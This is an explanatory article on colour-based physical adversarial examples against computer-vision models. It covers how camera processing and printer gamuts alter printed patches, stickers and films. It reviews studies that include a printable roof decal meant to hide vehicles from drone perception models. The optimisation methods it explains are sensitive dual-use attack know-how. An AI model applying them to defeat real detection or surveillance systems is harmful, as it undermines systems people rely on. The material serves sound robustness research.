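# Physical adversarial examples that rely on colour, and how cameras alter them

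## How a surface's colour becomes pixel values

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model err, often with little or no change that a person notices. In computer vision, researchers made the first ones by slightly changing a picture's pixel values and feeding the file straight to the model. A physical adversarial example is an object, surface or light pattern designed to make a vision model err when a camera records it. The attacker controls the ink, cloth, film or lamp but not the pixels, which the camera produces by a process the attacker may know poorly. Nearly every step of that process changes colour, so patterns that rely on colour are especially at risk of being recorded differently from what the attacker intended.

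The model under attack, called the victim model, may be a classifier (which gives the whole picture one label), a detector (which gives each object a box and a label) or a segmenter (which gives each pixel a label).

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio ran the first systematic test in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2016). They computed adversarial versions of pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, against the Inception v3 classifier, without allowing for the effects of a printer or camera. They printed these next to the unaltered originals, photographed the sheets with a phone under ordinary indoor light, cropped out each picture and gave the crops to the classifier.

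Their "fast" method moves every pixel value by the same amount $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the model's error $J$ for the true label $y$:

$$X^{adv} = X + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X, y)\big)$$

With $\epsilon = 16$ on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the classifier labelled 36.3% of the altered files correctly and 36.4% of their photographs, against 79.8% of the photographs of clean prints. Printing and photographing the images therefore barely weakened this attack. A finer method takes many small steps towards the label to which the model gives the lowest probability. Accuracy was 1.0% on the files this method produced but 60.0% on their photographs, not far below the 71.1% for clean prints. Each setting used 102 randomly chosen images, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 1.0% and 60.0% is large.

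Kurakin and colleagues defined the destruction rate as the share of adversarial images that the model gets right again after a transformation, counting only images it got right when clean and wrong when altered. For printing and photographing, the rate was 12.5% with the fast method and 72.2% with the finer one. When they then applied simpler changes in software, shifts of brightness and contrast destroyed under 5% of the fast and the basic iterative examples, and under 20% of the finest ones. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed many more, up to 80–90% for the iterative methods. None of these five changes shifted the balance between red, green and blue, the change that matters most for a coloured pattern.

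### Object, light and lens

Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, break a physical attack into four steps: compute the pattern digitally, make it, record it with a sensor, and let the recording reach the model. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, write the same chain as a formula:

$$x^{p}_{adv} = x + \mathcal{R}\big(\mathcal{M}(\delta), c\big)$$

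Here $\delta$ is the digital pattern, $\mathcal{M}$ is the manufacturing step (printing, for example), $\mathcal{R}$ is the camera's re-sampling of the result, and $c$ represents the conditions at that moment. The attack works if the model's output for $x^{p}_{adv}$ is wrong, and Wang and colleagues add the condition that the object should not look too odd to people. The plus sign is only a rough description, because a sticker replaces what lies behind it and coloured light multiplies what a surface reflects. But the formula correctly shows that $\delta$ reaches the model only through $\mathcal{M}$ and $\mathcal{R}$.

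An attacker can act on the object, with a printed patch, a painted car or a patterned shirt; on the light between object and camera, with a projector or a lamp; or on the camera itself. Two experiments with lenses show that physics strongly limits what an attacker can do with colour at the camera.

Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, stuck a transparent sheet with a few small printed dots over a lens. A dot that close to the lens is far out of focus, so it appears in the picture as a large translucent blur. Li and colleagues modelled each pixel as a mixture, $(1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\gamma$, where $x$ is the original colour, $\gamma$ the colour of the dot and $\alpha$ a weight that fades with distance from the dot's centre. Below a certain size, printing a smaller dot makes the blur more transparent but no smaller, so the sticker cannot produce fine detail. Many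 colours are also impossible to produce. Li and colleagues printed 50 colours, compared the printed values with what the camera recorded, and limited the attack to ten of them. When they allowed any colour and opacity, one digital pattern fooled the classifier on 83% of test images of a street sign, but it needed bright colours that printed dots could not produce through the lens.

The stickers still fooled the classifier within these limits. Li and colleagues put six dots on the lens and filmed 1000 frames for each of five pairings of an object with a wrong target label, from many angles and distances. The classifier labelled a computer keyboard as a keyboard in 271 frames and as a mouse in 548. Across the five videos, it gave the attacker's chosen label in about 52% of frames and the right one in about 27%. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so 1000 frames provide much less evidence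 than 1000 independent trials.

In *Adversarial Color Film*, Hu and Shi (2022) put a film of one uniform colour, with no pattern, in front of the lens. They searched only over the film's red, green and blue values and its strength. For 95.9% of 1000 ImageNet pictures, they found a simulated film that changed the classifier's answer. Real printed films succeeded on 80.8% of 26 indoor samples and 86.7% of 105 outdoor ones. A blue film made the classifier label a mud turtle as a jellyfish, which Hu and Shi attribute to the training data, where most jellyfish swim in front of blue water. They state that the choice of camera makes no difference to their attack, but they used only one phone model in the physical tests.

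Work on this third place continues, for instance in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), which deals with passive optical attacks on the camera's side.

### What the sensor measures

Colour science has a compact equation for what happens when light falls on a surface and bounces into a camera. In the form that Mackiewicz, Rivertz and Finlayson (2019), in *Spherical sampling methods for the calculation of metamer mismatch volumes*, use, the response of colour channel $i$ is

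$$\phi_i = \int_{\lambda_{min}}^{\lambda_{max}} e(\lambda)\, r(\lambda)\, c_i(\lambda)\, d\lambda, \qquad i = \text{red, green, blue}$$

The illuminant $e(\lambda)$ is how much light the lamp or the sun supplies at wavelength $\lambda$. The reflectance $r(\lambda)$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that light the surface reflects. The sensitivity $c_i(\lambda)$ is how strongly the sensor responds at that wavelength behind its red, green or blue filter. Multiplying the three at each wavelength and summing over the spectrum gives one number per channel, so the camera reduces the whole spectrum of reflected light to three numbers.

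The three places of attack change this equation in different ways. A printed patch alters $r$, and a projector alters $e$. A coloured film on the lens adds a factor for its own transmission, which in effect gives the camera a new set of filters. Silicon sensors also respond to infrared light, which most colour cameras block with an infrared-cut filter. Many sensors read their rows one after another (a rolling shutter), so under a flickering lamp $e$ differs from row to row.

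The sum discards so much information that two different spectra can produce the same three numbers. Such spectra are called metamers, but only for a given observer. In an invented example, two surfaces reflect blue and green light identically, but surface A reflects 40% of both orange and deep red light, while surface B reflects 10% of the orange and 70% of the deep red. Only the red channel responds to these two bands. A camera whose red filter weights them equally records $0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.40$ for A and $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.40$ for B, so it records the same colour for both surfaces. A second camera, which weights orange at 0.2 and deep red at 0.8, records 0.40 for A and 0.58 for B. Mackiewicz and colleagues call this observer-induced mismatch. Mismatch can also be illumination-induced. If the lamp emits half as much deep red, the first camera records 0.30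 for A and 0.225 for B.

Two colours that match to the eye, or to one camera, may not match to another camera. Kwon (2026), in *PEACE-TEST-PROTOCOL*, gives an extreme case, from a simulation about examination papers that cameras cannot read. Kwon computed a pair of ink spectra that match perfectly for the standard human observer under daylight, then evaluated them with the measured filter sensitivities of 28 cameras. All 28 recorded a difference, with a contrast between 0.18 and 0.71 in the most affected channel. The inks also differed for 151 individuals with normal colour vision, by a median of 9.1 on the CIEDE2000 scale, where about 1 is barely visible. When Kwon also required the inks to match for 14 of the cameras, the only solution was two identical inks. An optimiser picked the original spectra to differ as much as possible within a narrow band, so the differences will be smaller for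 ordinary prints.

### Inside the camera

The sensor's raw measurements form a RAW image, which the image signal processor (ISP), a chip or software program, turns into a photograph. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) classified 42 security papers on cameras in autonomous vehicles and placed only five at the layer that contains the ISP, so most attack research has treated the camera as if it recorded the scene unaltered.

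**Colour filter array and demosaicing.** A photodiode cannot distinguish colours, so manufacturers lay a mosaic of filters over the sensor. The usual mosaic, the Bayer pattern, has one red, two green and one blue filter in every two-by-two block of pixels. Demosaicing then estimates the two missing colours at each pixel from neighbouring pixels. *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) notes that two thirds of the colour values in a finished picture are therefore estimated.

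This can go badly wrong for a fine pattern. One example is a pattern of pure red and pure cyan stripes, each exactly one pixel wide on the sensor, whose true average is grey. If the red stripes fall on the columns that hold the red filters, every pixel behind a red filter records full red, and every pixel behind a blue filter, in the other columns, records full blue. Half of the green pixels record 1 and the other half 0. Plain averaging of neighbours turns this into a speckled magenta. If the stripes move sideways by one pixel, red and blue both fall to zero and the result is green. In practice, lens blur softens the effect, and better algorithms weight neighbours by similarity to avoid averaging across edges, but an attacker still cannot rely on colour detail near the scale of the mosaic. An attacker can also exploit the effect. Kühr and colleagues describe an attack in which a pattern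 interferes with the sensor's grid and the resulting moiré (false bands where two regular patterns overlap) misleads a classifier.

Car cameras often use other filter mosaics. In the RCCC type, three of every four pixels are clear and one is red, so the sensor cannot distinguish green from blue. If a patch depends on the difference between those two colours, that difference is lost before any software runs.

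A white sheet looks white to people both in sunshine and under a yellowish bulb, although the light that reaches the eye is quite different. Cameras imitate this through white balance. They estimate the colour of the light and multiply each of the red, green and blue channels by a gain, which is the inverse of the light's estimated value in that channel. Some cameras offer fixed presets, but more commonly an algorithm makes the estimate from the picture itself, so a coloured patch can affect its own correction. A simple algorithm might assume that the average of a scene is grey, in which case a large, strongly red patch lowers the red gain for the entire picture, including the patch. Small patches have less influence on the estimate, but the same gains still apply to them.

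**Colour correction.** The balanced values still depend on the sensor's colour filters, which Delbracio and colleagues stress are specific to its make and model. A three-by-three matrix converts the values to a standard colour space, correcting what *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) describes as systematic spectral differences between the sensor's responses and the desired space. The matrix cannot undo metamerism, because two surfaces with the same values before the conversion still have the same values after it.

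Such matrices can also push saturated colours past the maximum value of 1. They usually subtract some of the other channels to compensate for the overlap between filters. Suppose the new red is 1.6 times the old red, minus 0.4 times green, minus 0.2 times blue (invented weights, which add up to one so that greys stay grey). A patch colour of (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) then gets a red value of 1.38, and (0.75, 0.1, 0.1) gets 1.14. If the camera clips both to 1, the two different reds end up with the same red value. Many cameras then apply a lookup table that adjusts colours to taste. Delbracio and colleagues note that manufacturers may tune one camera model differently for different regions, with more vivid colours in Asia and South America than in Europe and North America.

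Every sensor produces random noise, and the small sensors in phones produce a lot of it. Denoising algorithms reduce this noise by averaging similar pixels. They also tend to remove weak, fine-grained variation, which looks much like noise, while large areas of strong colour survive. *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026), which concerns image detail in general, reports that denoising and demosaicing are the main source of distortion in its baseline pipeline, where the colour and tone steps are invertible.

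Some evidence from patches is consistent with this. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) builds patches from superpixels, which are clusters of neighbouring pixels. These patches tended to outperform a standard patch at most of the tested distances. But distance also shrinks and blurs the pattern, so the test does not isolate the ISP's effect.

**Tone curve.** Up to this point the numbers are proportional to light. A tone curve compresses the 10 to 14 bits of a RAW value into the 8 to 10 bits of an ordinary picture and assigns more of the available levels to dark tones. A common approximation raises each value to the power $1/2.2$, a "gamma" of 2.2. The same increase in light therefore changes a dark pixel more than a bright one. Raising the linear value from 0.05 to 0.10 moves a pixel by about 24 levels out of 255, while raising it from 0.85 to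 0.90 moves it by about 6. Ratios between channels shrink as well. A patch that reflects eight times as much red as green gets a red pixel value only about 2.6 times the green one.

Finally, the camera compresses and saves the picture, typically as a JPEG, which discards fine detail. Many encoders also use chroma subsampling, storing brightness for every pixel but colour only for small blocks, often two by two. A pattern that alternates colours pixel by pixel at equal brightness is therefore among the least likely to survive. The high destruction rates that Kurakin and colleagues measured for JPEG are consistent with this, though their perturbations varied in brightness as well as colour.

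The order of the stages is not fixed. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide attacked two hardware ISPs that order them differently. One applies white balance and a first round of denoising before demosaicing, and later processes brightness and colour separately. The other corrects colour last, after tone mapping. Tone mapping applies a curve and colour correction applies a matrix, so swapping the two changes the result. *Image color correction, enhancement, and editing* (2021) concludes more generally that the details vary with manufacturer and model, so different cameras produce different colours from the same scene.

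Phan and colleagues also measured how much an attack's success depends on accounting for the camera. They displayed adversarial images on a screen and photographed them through a simple three-element lens and one of the hardware ISPs. Perturbations computed as if the camera changed nothing succeeded 0.1% of the time. With the same limit on their size, perturbations computed with a model of the camera succeeded up to 95% of the time. The model was a neural network trained to imitate the whole camera, from the displayed image through lens and sensor to the finished picture, whereas a proxy ISP imitates only the step from RAW image to finished picture. The fast examples from Kurakin and colleagues survived a phone camera without such a model, probably because the kind of attack was different. Kurakin and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success and allowed coarse perturbations, while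 the illustrated example from Phan and colleagues had to get a monkey classified as a Japanese paper screen.

### One patch under two white balances

A small change can alter the hue of a patch, as this calculation with invented numbers shows. The sensor's linear response to the patch is (0.20, 0.30, 0.15) for red, green and blue. To keep the arithmetic short, the calculation omits the colour matrix and applies only white balance and a gamma of 2.2.

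| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor response | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| First gains | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Balanced values | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Pixel values | 168 | 148 | 141 |
| Second gains | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Balanced values | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Pixel values | 148 | 148 | 160 |

The first red value, for example, is $255 \times 0.40^{1/2.2} \approx 168$. The patch is reddish with the first set of gains and bluish with the second, although the patch, the lamp and the sensor's response are the same. The gains could differ because two cameras estimate the light differently, or because something large and colourful has entered the frame of a single camera. When the lamp changes, the sensor's response changes too, and a good white balance cancels much of the shift.

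A shift of twenty levels in pixel value probably won't matter if the attack requires only some strong colour in a certain place, but an attack that depends on a particular red next to a particular green has a much smaller margin for error.

### Measuring success, and optimising for many conditions at once

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the model errs as the attacker wants. Li and colleagues count each video frame as a trial, and one sticker has to work for all frames. In their digital test, Hu and Shi count each picture as a trial, and the search may pick a new film for each, so their 95.9% is not comparable with the 52% for stickers. A targeted attack is harder than an untargeted one because it needs a chosen wrong answer rather than any wrong answer.

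Results also depend on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the victim model's internals, including its parameters, and can compute directly which colour change raises the error. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists three methods for black-box attacks, where the attacker lacks this access: querying the model and observing its outputs, building a surrogate model, or relying on the tendency of adversarial examples to transfer between models. In physical attacks, the same distinction applies to the camera, and the attacker's knowledge of the camera may differ from their knowledge of the model. Phan and colleagues knew their classifier completely but treated the hardware ISPs as black boxes.

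The standard tool against unknown conditions comes from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Their method, expectation over transformation, optimises a pattern for its average effect over many simulated viewing conditions:

$$\underset{x'}{\arg\max}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y_t \mid t(x')\big) - \lambda\,\big\lVert \mathrm{LAB}(t(x')) - \mathrm{LAB}(t(x)) \big\rVert_2\Big]$$

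$x$ is the original texture and $x'$ the altered one. $T$ is a collection of transformations, and each $t$ in it represents one way the texture might appear to the model, such as rotated, farther away, brighter or with added noise. The first term rewards a high probability for the target label $y_t$. The second penalises visible change, measured in LAB, a colour space in which distance roughly matches the difference people perceive, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. At every step the algorithm draws a new batch of transformations, averages their gradients and adjusts the texture slightly.

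For 3D-printed objects, Athalye and colleagues included colour errors in $T$. They multiplied each channel by its own random factor between 0.7 and 1.3 and added its own random offset, in addition to varying overall brightness. In pixel values, the white-balance example above multiplies red by about 0.88 and blue by about 1.14, which is well within this range. They then printed a turtle meant to be classified as a rifle and a baseball meant to be classified as an espresso, and took 100 photographs of each while walking around it. Although the printed colours visibly differed from the design, the classifier labelled 82% of the turtle photographs "rifle", 16% as something else wrong and 2% "turtle". The turtle therefore succeeded in 82% of photographs as a targeted attack and 98% as an untargeted one. For the baseball, 59% of photographs were labelled "espresso", 31% as something else wrong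 and 10% "baseball".

Athalye and colleagues found that covering a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger, more visible change to the object, and they don't guarantee that the method works outside that range. Their colour model is also crude. It shifts a whole channel at once and doesn't include demosaicing, compression, or anything like a lookup table that alters only the reds. Averaging can also hide a complete failure on one camera, since a pattern that works on nine out of ten simulated cameras and never on the tenth still scores 90%.

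Expectation over transformation remains the common choice, according to *AdvScene* (2026), often together with a non-printability score, a penalty that pushes colours towards those a printer can produce. The alternative is to measure the colour change. *TRAP* (2026), which deals with printed patches against robot-control models, reports that a patch optimised only digitally generally loses its effect once printed. Its solution is to photograph a printed board of reference colours and train a small neural network on the pairs of designed and recorded colours. The optimiser can then work with the colours the camera will record, instead of defending against a range of possible errors. But the network's colour map describes only the printer, camera and lighting used for that set of photographs. Athalye and colleagues had decided against a colour map because their 3D printer's colours varied from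 one print to the next.

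## Printed patches and the colours a printer can make

An optimiser that works on pixel values can use any of about 16.7 million colours. A printer can produce only some of these, called its gamut, and it replaces every other colour with one from the gamut. If an attacker ignores this limit, the printed pattern will differ from the one they designed.

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), accounted for printing error when they designed printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition. Their initial digital attack, which could change any pixel of the face, succeeded in every attempt and changed the average pixel by only 1.7 levels out of 255. Printing and scanning a perturbation, however, shifted its average pixel by 22.9 levels (standard deviation 38.2), about thirteen times as much. They therefore confined the attack to the frames, which cover about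 6.5% of the picture, and allowed large colour changes there.

The pattern $r$ on the frames minimises a sum of three terms:

$$\sum_{x \in X} \mathrm{loss}\big(f(x+r),\, c_t\big) + \kappa_1\, TV(r) + \kappa_2\, NPS(r)$$

$X$ is a set of photographs of the wearer, $f$ is the network, and $c_t$ is the person for whom the network should mistake the wearer. The total variation $TV$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it favours smooth areas, which cameras record more reliably. $NPS$ is the non-printability score. For a pixel of colour $\hat p$ it is

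$$NPS(\hat p) = \prod_{p \in P} |\hat p - p|$$

where $P$ is a list of printable colours, each written as red, green and blue values between 0 and 1. If the pixel's colour is on the list, one factor is zero, so the whole product is zero. The score of the pattern is the sum over its pixels.

Sharif and colleagues filled the list by printing a palette that sampled a fifth of the RGB colour space and photographing it. The photograph contained more than 10,000 distinct colours, too many for a fast computation, so they chose 30 to represent the full set.

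Because the score multiplies a pixel's distances from 30 printable colours, it can be close to zero even when the pixel matches none of them well. To take invented distances, a pixel at 0.6 from every colour scores $0.6^{30}$, about 0.0000002, which is practically the same as a perfect match. A pixel at 1.2 from every colour scores about 237. The penalty is therefore steep for extreme colours and almost flat for many others that the printer may also be unable to make.

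Printers also shift colours within their gamut. Sharif and colleagues recorded these shifts as a map $m$ from requested to printed colours. To print the colour $p$, they requested the colour $\tilde p$ that made $|p - m(\tilde p)|$ smallest. If a red prints too dark, for example, this means requesting a lighter one. This correction doesn't work for colours outside the gamut, because no request produces them.

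Three of the researchers wore the frames in a room without exterior windows, at a fixed distance from the camera. Each attack was tested on 30 to 50 photographs per person. Across six combinations of wearer and network, the frames hid the wearer's identity in 80–100% of photographs. When the wearer had to pass for one randomly chosen person, four combinations succeeded in 88–100% of photographs and two in about 16%. One wearer needed larger frames, covering 10% of the picture, against one of the networks. These rates are for the complete method, so they don't measure the effect of the colour terms alone.

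Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, criticise the score for using a fixed reference palette instead of a measurement of the printer. This is only partly fair to the original score, since Sharif and colleagues photographed a printed palette. The criticism applies better to later work that uses the formula without the measurement. For example, *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) defines the score as the average distance between a patch's pixels and a list of printable colours, but the formula doesn't tie the list to a particular printer. Even with a measured list, the score is only a penalty, so the optimised patch can still contain some unprintable colours if they fool the model well enough.

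### Making the measured gamut a hard limit

Shrestha and colleagues designed a decal for the roof of a vehicle to hide it from models that analyse drone pictures taken from almost directly overhead. They ran most of the study on rendered images of a simulated city, but took the colours from a real printer.

They printed a chart of 216 evenly spaced colours (six levels each of red, green and blue) and scanned it. The median CIEDE2000 difference between the requested and printed colours was 14.4, which is clearly visible, and for one colour in twenty it was 24.9 or more. The prints were also much duller. Mean chroma, which measures distance from grey, fell 46%, from 60.1 for the requested colours to 32.7 for the printed ones. Chroma is calculated as $C^* = \sqrt{(a^*)^2 + (b^*)^2}$, where $a^*$ and $b^*$ are the two colour axes of LAB space.

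A scanner has its own lamp and filters, so these numbers depend on the scanner as well as the printer and paper. A drone's camera could record somewhat different colours when photographing the same chart in sunlight.

To use the measurement, the optimiser passes the pattern $\delta$ through a simulated production process at every step:

$$x' = (1-\alpha)\, x + \alpha\; C\big(T(\Pi(\delta))\big)$$

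$\Pi$ keeps the pattern within the physical limits, $T$ places it on the roof in the right perspective, and $C$ randomly varies the paper, the ink's response, the gloss and the light. The mask $\alpha$ then blends the result into the picture $x$. Using expectation over transformation, the optimiser averages over these variations and adjusts $\delta$ to lower the model's confidence that the vehicle's pixels belong to a vehicle.

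One of the limits in $\Pi$ is on detail. The pattern is 256 dots wide on a two-metre decal, and each image pixel covers 5.6 cm of ground, so about $256 \times 0.056 / 2.0 \approx 7.2$ dots fit across one pixel. The camera averages out detail this fine, so $\Pi$ blurs it beforehand.

The colour limit works as follows. A clustering step reduces the measured chart to eight colours, which Shrestha and colleagues call inks, although the printer mixes them from its cartridges. $\Pi$ then snaps each region of the pattern to one of these inks. Snapping alone gives the optimiser little guidance about which ink to try next, so a penalty guides it:

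$$\mathcal{L}_{ink} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\beta \log \sum_k e^{-\Delta E(\delta(u),\, c_k)/\beta}\Big] \Big/ \Delta_{ref}$$

$\Delta E$ is the CIEDE2000 difference between the pattern's colour at point $u$ and ink $c_k$, and $\Delta_{ref}$ sets the scale. The logarithm of the sum is a soft version of the distance to the nearest ink. With the study's setting of $\beta = 0.25$, if a colour lies 2.0, 2.5 and 6.0 from three inks, the nearest ink exerts 88% of the pull on it, the next 12% and the last practically none. A plain minimum would ignore the second ink, even though it is nearly as close. Another penalty applies only when a colour is further than $\Delta_{ref}$ from every ink.

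The penalties steer the search towards printable colours, and snapping each colour to the nearest printable one ensures that the final patch uses only those colours. The median distance from the patch's colours to the nearest printable colour was 0.0 when the patch was limited to the measured inks and 8.0 when it could use the unmeasured colour cube.

### What an ordinary decal does to the model

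To test whether the printer's limits weaken an attack, Shrestha and colleagues first defined success. A trial is one view of one vehicle, and it counts only if the victim model finds the vehicle in the clean picture. The model's box or mask must overlap the true one by at least half, measured as the shared area divided by the total area the two cover. The attack succeeds if the model then fails to find the vehicle in the same view with the decal in place.

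But any large object on a roof can confuse a model, whatever its colours. The study therefore includes a size-matched control: the ordinary cargo marking from which the optimisation started, at the same size and in the same views. The figure of interest is

$$\text{net} = \text{success rate of the patch} - \text{success rate of the control}$$

The control greatly affects how the results should be interpreted. CLIPSeg is an open-vocabulary segmenter, so the user describes in words what it should find. When prompted with "a car", it missed the vehicle in 32.6% of the trials with the ordinary marking. Adding an object can also improve segmentation. SegFormer-B0, a segmenter with a fixed list of classes (closed-set), misses much of the featureless body of a box truck, and even a plain grey square on the roof improved its mask in 96% of the views of that truck.

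### The same patch with two sets of colours

The central experiment compares two kinds of patch that differ only in their permitted colours. One uses the colour cube and the other the measured inks. All seventeen recorded settings, including size, number of steps and target models, are the same for both. Shrestha and colleagues optimised each kind with three random seeds and tested the six resulting patches on 2534 views of three vehicles that were not used in the optimisation.

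The patches were tested on eleven models. CLIPSeg was run with three prompts, which brought the number of test conditions to thirteen, but with the prompt "a vehicle seen from above" it found no vehicles even in clean pictures, so only twelve conditions have results. The attacker had white-box access to SegFormer-B0 and the detector RetinaNet, and the patches had to transfer to all the others.

The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the seeds. In the last column, "apart" means that every seed of one patch did better than every seed of the other. Small mismatches in the differences come from rounding.

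| Victim | Control | Cube colours | Measured colours | Difference | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Closed-set segmenters** | | | | | |
| DeepLabv3-R101 | 17.3 | 65.5 | 77.5 | +12.0 | apart |
| SegFormer-B0 | 0.1 | 10.6 | 14.7 | +4.1 | apart |
| SegFormer-B2 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 | +0.5 | apart |
| FCN-R50 | 1.2 | 18.7 | 21.3 | +2.5 | overlap |
| UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T | 1.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | +1.0 | overlap |
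| UPerNet-Swin-T | 0.3 | 3.7 | 3.5 | −0.3 | overlap |
| **Open-vocabulary segmenter** | | | | | |
| CLIPSeg, "a car" | 32.6 | 55.3 | 43.4 | −12.0 | apart |
| CLIPSeg, "a parked car" | 37.0 | 53.6 | 41.4 | −12.2 | apart |
| **Detectors** | | | | | |
| YOLOv8n | 3.7 | 6.2 | 4.4 | −1.8 | apart |
| FCOS | 4.9 | 6.6 | 5.6 | −1.0 | apart |
| Faster R-CNN | 1.1 | 3.4 | 2.7 | −0.7 | barely apart |
| RetinaNet | 3.4 | 5.4 | 5.1 | −0.2 | overlap |

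Limiting the patch to printable colours made it stronger against three of the six closed-set segmenters, but weaker against the open-vocabulary segmenter and two of the four detectors. For Faster R-CNN, the gap between the seeds is 0.04 percentage points, which Shrestha and colleagues treat as unresolved. With only one seed, the measured colours had produced the stronger patch against all six closed-set segmenters, so repeating the experiment with more seeds changed the conclusion considerably.

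Three seeds per patch is still a small sample. If the colours made no difference, the two groups of three results would fail to overlap by chance one time in ten, or in about one of the twelve conditions. The table has seven such results, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the same six patches were used against every victim, so the twelve rows aren't independent evidence.

The effects also vary widely. For SegFormer-B2, the rate rises from 1.2% to 1.7%. DeepLabv3-R101 shows the largest gain, but it detected the vehicle in only 678 of the 2534 clean views, so its rates describe about a quarter of the test set. Neither patch had much effect on the detectors. The measured-colour patch scored 4.4 points against YOLOv8n, but an ordinary marking of the same size accounts for 3.7 of them.

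All these rates come from rendered pictures, where the cube patch keeps colours the printer cannot make. Shrestha and colleagues printed only the measured-colour patch, so nobody knows how well the cube patch would work on paper, where the printer would replace half of its colours with ones at least 8 units away.

### Dull colours, few colours, or the right colours

Fewer colours can help an attacker, perhaps because a smaller, duller palette keeps the optimiser from working on structure that the camera will blur anyway. Shrestha and colleagues tested this explanation with eleven more patches against SegFormer-B0, changing only the palette.

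| What varied | Palettes | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean chroma, with eight inks | 16.4 / 32.8 / 47.7 / 58.6 | 10.3 / 15.1 / 14.6 / 14.2 |
| Number of inks, with chroma near 33 | 3 / 5 / 8 / 16 / 32 | 11.0 / 11.9 / 15.1 / 10.7 / 12.6 |
| Hues, with eight inks and the measured lightness and chroma | three random draws | 3.5 / 11.3 / 13.6 |

The measured palette is the one with eight inks and a chroma of 32.8. Making its colours as saturated as the cube's, or more so, barely changed the result, so dullness does not explain the advantage. Only the very dull palette did worse. The result also showed no trend with the number of inks.

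The random palettes have about the same lightness and chroma as the measured one, but different hues. Success rates across these palettes have a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points, about three times the 1.8 points between seeds. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the particular colours matter more than their number or saturation, but do not establish why.

The test rules out the two simple explanations fairly well, but the evidence for hue is weaker. Each palette had only one run, and differences below about four points could be due to the seed, so only one of the three random palettes, the one at 3.5%, is clearly worse than the measured palette. If hues do matter this much, the main experiment is also limited because it compared only one printer's colours with one cube, and another printer's colours might happen to work better or worse.

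Colour is only one of the limits on a printed decal. In a separate comparison using a smaller patch, the success rate on SegFormer-B0 fell from 4.2% with unconstrained pixels to 0.1% with all the limits applied, including the blur, large uniform areas, the palette and a required resemblance to the original marking. The number of values the optimiser could set fell from 196,608 to 378.

Needing one patch to work on every vehicle from every position also restricts the attacker. On 24 selected views, a printable patch for all vehicles succeeded in 41.7% and one with free pixels in 58.3%. When Shrestha and colleagues computed a new patch for each view, both the printable and the free patches succeeded in all 24. This last test was digital and scored each patch on the same picture it was fitted to, so the result is an upper limit rather than what a realistic attack would achieve. Still, it shows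 that printable colours are enough to fool this model when the attacker knows the viewing conditions exactly.

### What zero successes can show

For the physical test, Shrestha and colleagues stuck printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each scene with and without the decal, from close enough to imitate a drone's altitude. They took 24 pairs of photographs, 21 of them at altitudes within the simulated range. RetinaNet found the vehicle in both photographs of all 21 pairs.

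Zero successes do not mean a success rate of zero. If the true rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the probability of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The upper bound is the rate at which this probability drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With $n = 21$, this gives $1 - 0.05^{1/21} \approx 0.133$. If the true rate were above 13.3%, 21 failures in a row would occur less than 5% of the time.

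Shrestha and colleagues compare this bound with a simulated success rate of 0.121 for views from nearly overhead. Since 0.121 is below 0.133, the experiment does not show that the printed decal works less well than the simulated one. A true rate of 0.121 would give 21 straight failures only about 7% of the time, though, and 24 would have been enough to exclude it. The 0.121 figure does not appear in their results tables, which list a success rate of about 5% for the measured-colour patch against RetinaNet over all viewing angles. At that rate, 21 straight failures would happen about a third of the time, so the test could not reliably distinguish the attack from one that never works.

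The 21 pairs also come from only seven camera poses, and photographs from the same pose tend to be alike. If each pose counted as a single trial, the upper bound would be $1 - 0.05^{1/7} \approx 0.35$. The three pairs outside the range were the closest ones, and the decal worked in one of them. Shrestha and colleagues disclose that they left these pairs out because of the altitude. Including them would give one success in the 23 pairs where the model found the clean vehicle, and an upper bound of about 0.19.

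That single success fits the simulation, where the patch worked far better from low altitudes. On SegFormer-B0, the rate for near-overhead views was 69.1% at 19 to 30 metres and 3.6% at 50 to 63 metres. The rate varied much less with the simulated time of day, from 10.8% to 17.4%. The physical test provided no check on these segmentation results, because SegFormer-B0 found the toy vehicles in only 5 of the 24 clean photographs.

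### Learning how printing and photographing change colour

A measured gamut shows which colours a printer can make, but not how the victim's camera will record them. The colour map in *TRAP*, the printed-patch attack on robot-control models, estimates the recorded colours with a small neural network that has two hidden layers of 16 units each and 387 parameters in total.

Sharif and colleagues used their map to correct the finished pattern before printing. In *TRAP*, the map is part of the optimisation, so the optimiser can drop a colour that comes out badly and search for one that works. Because the network handles one colour at a time, it cannot represent blur, sharpening or a shadow across part of the patch.

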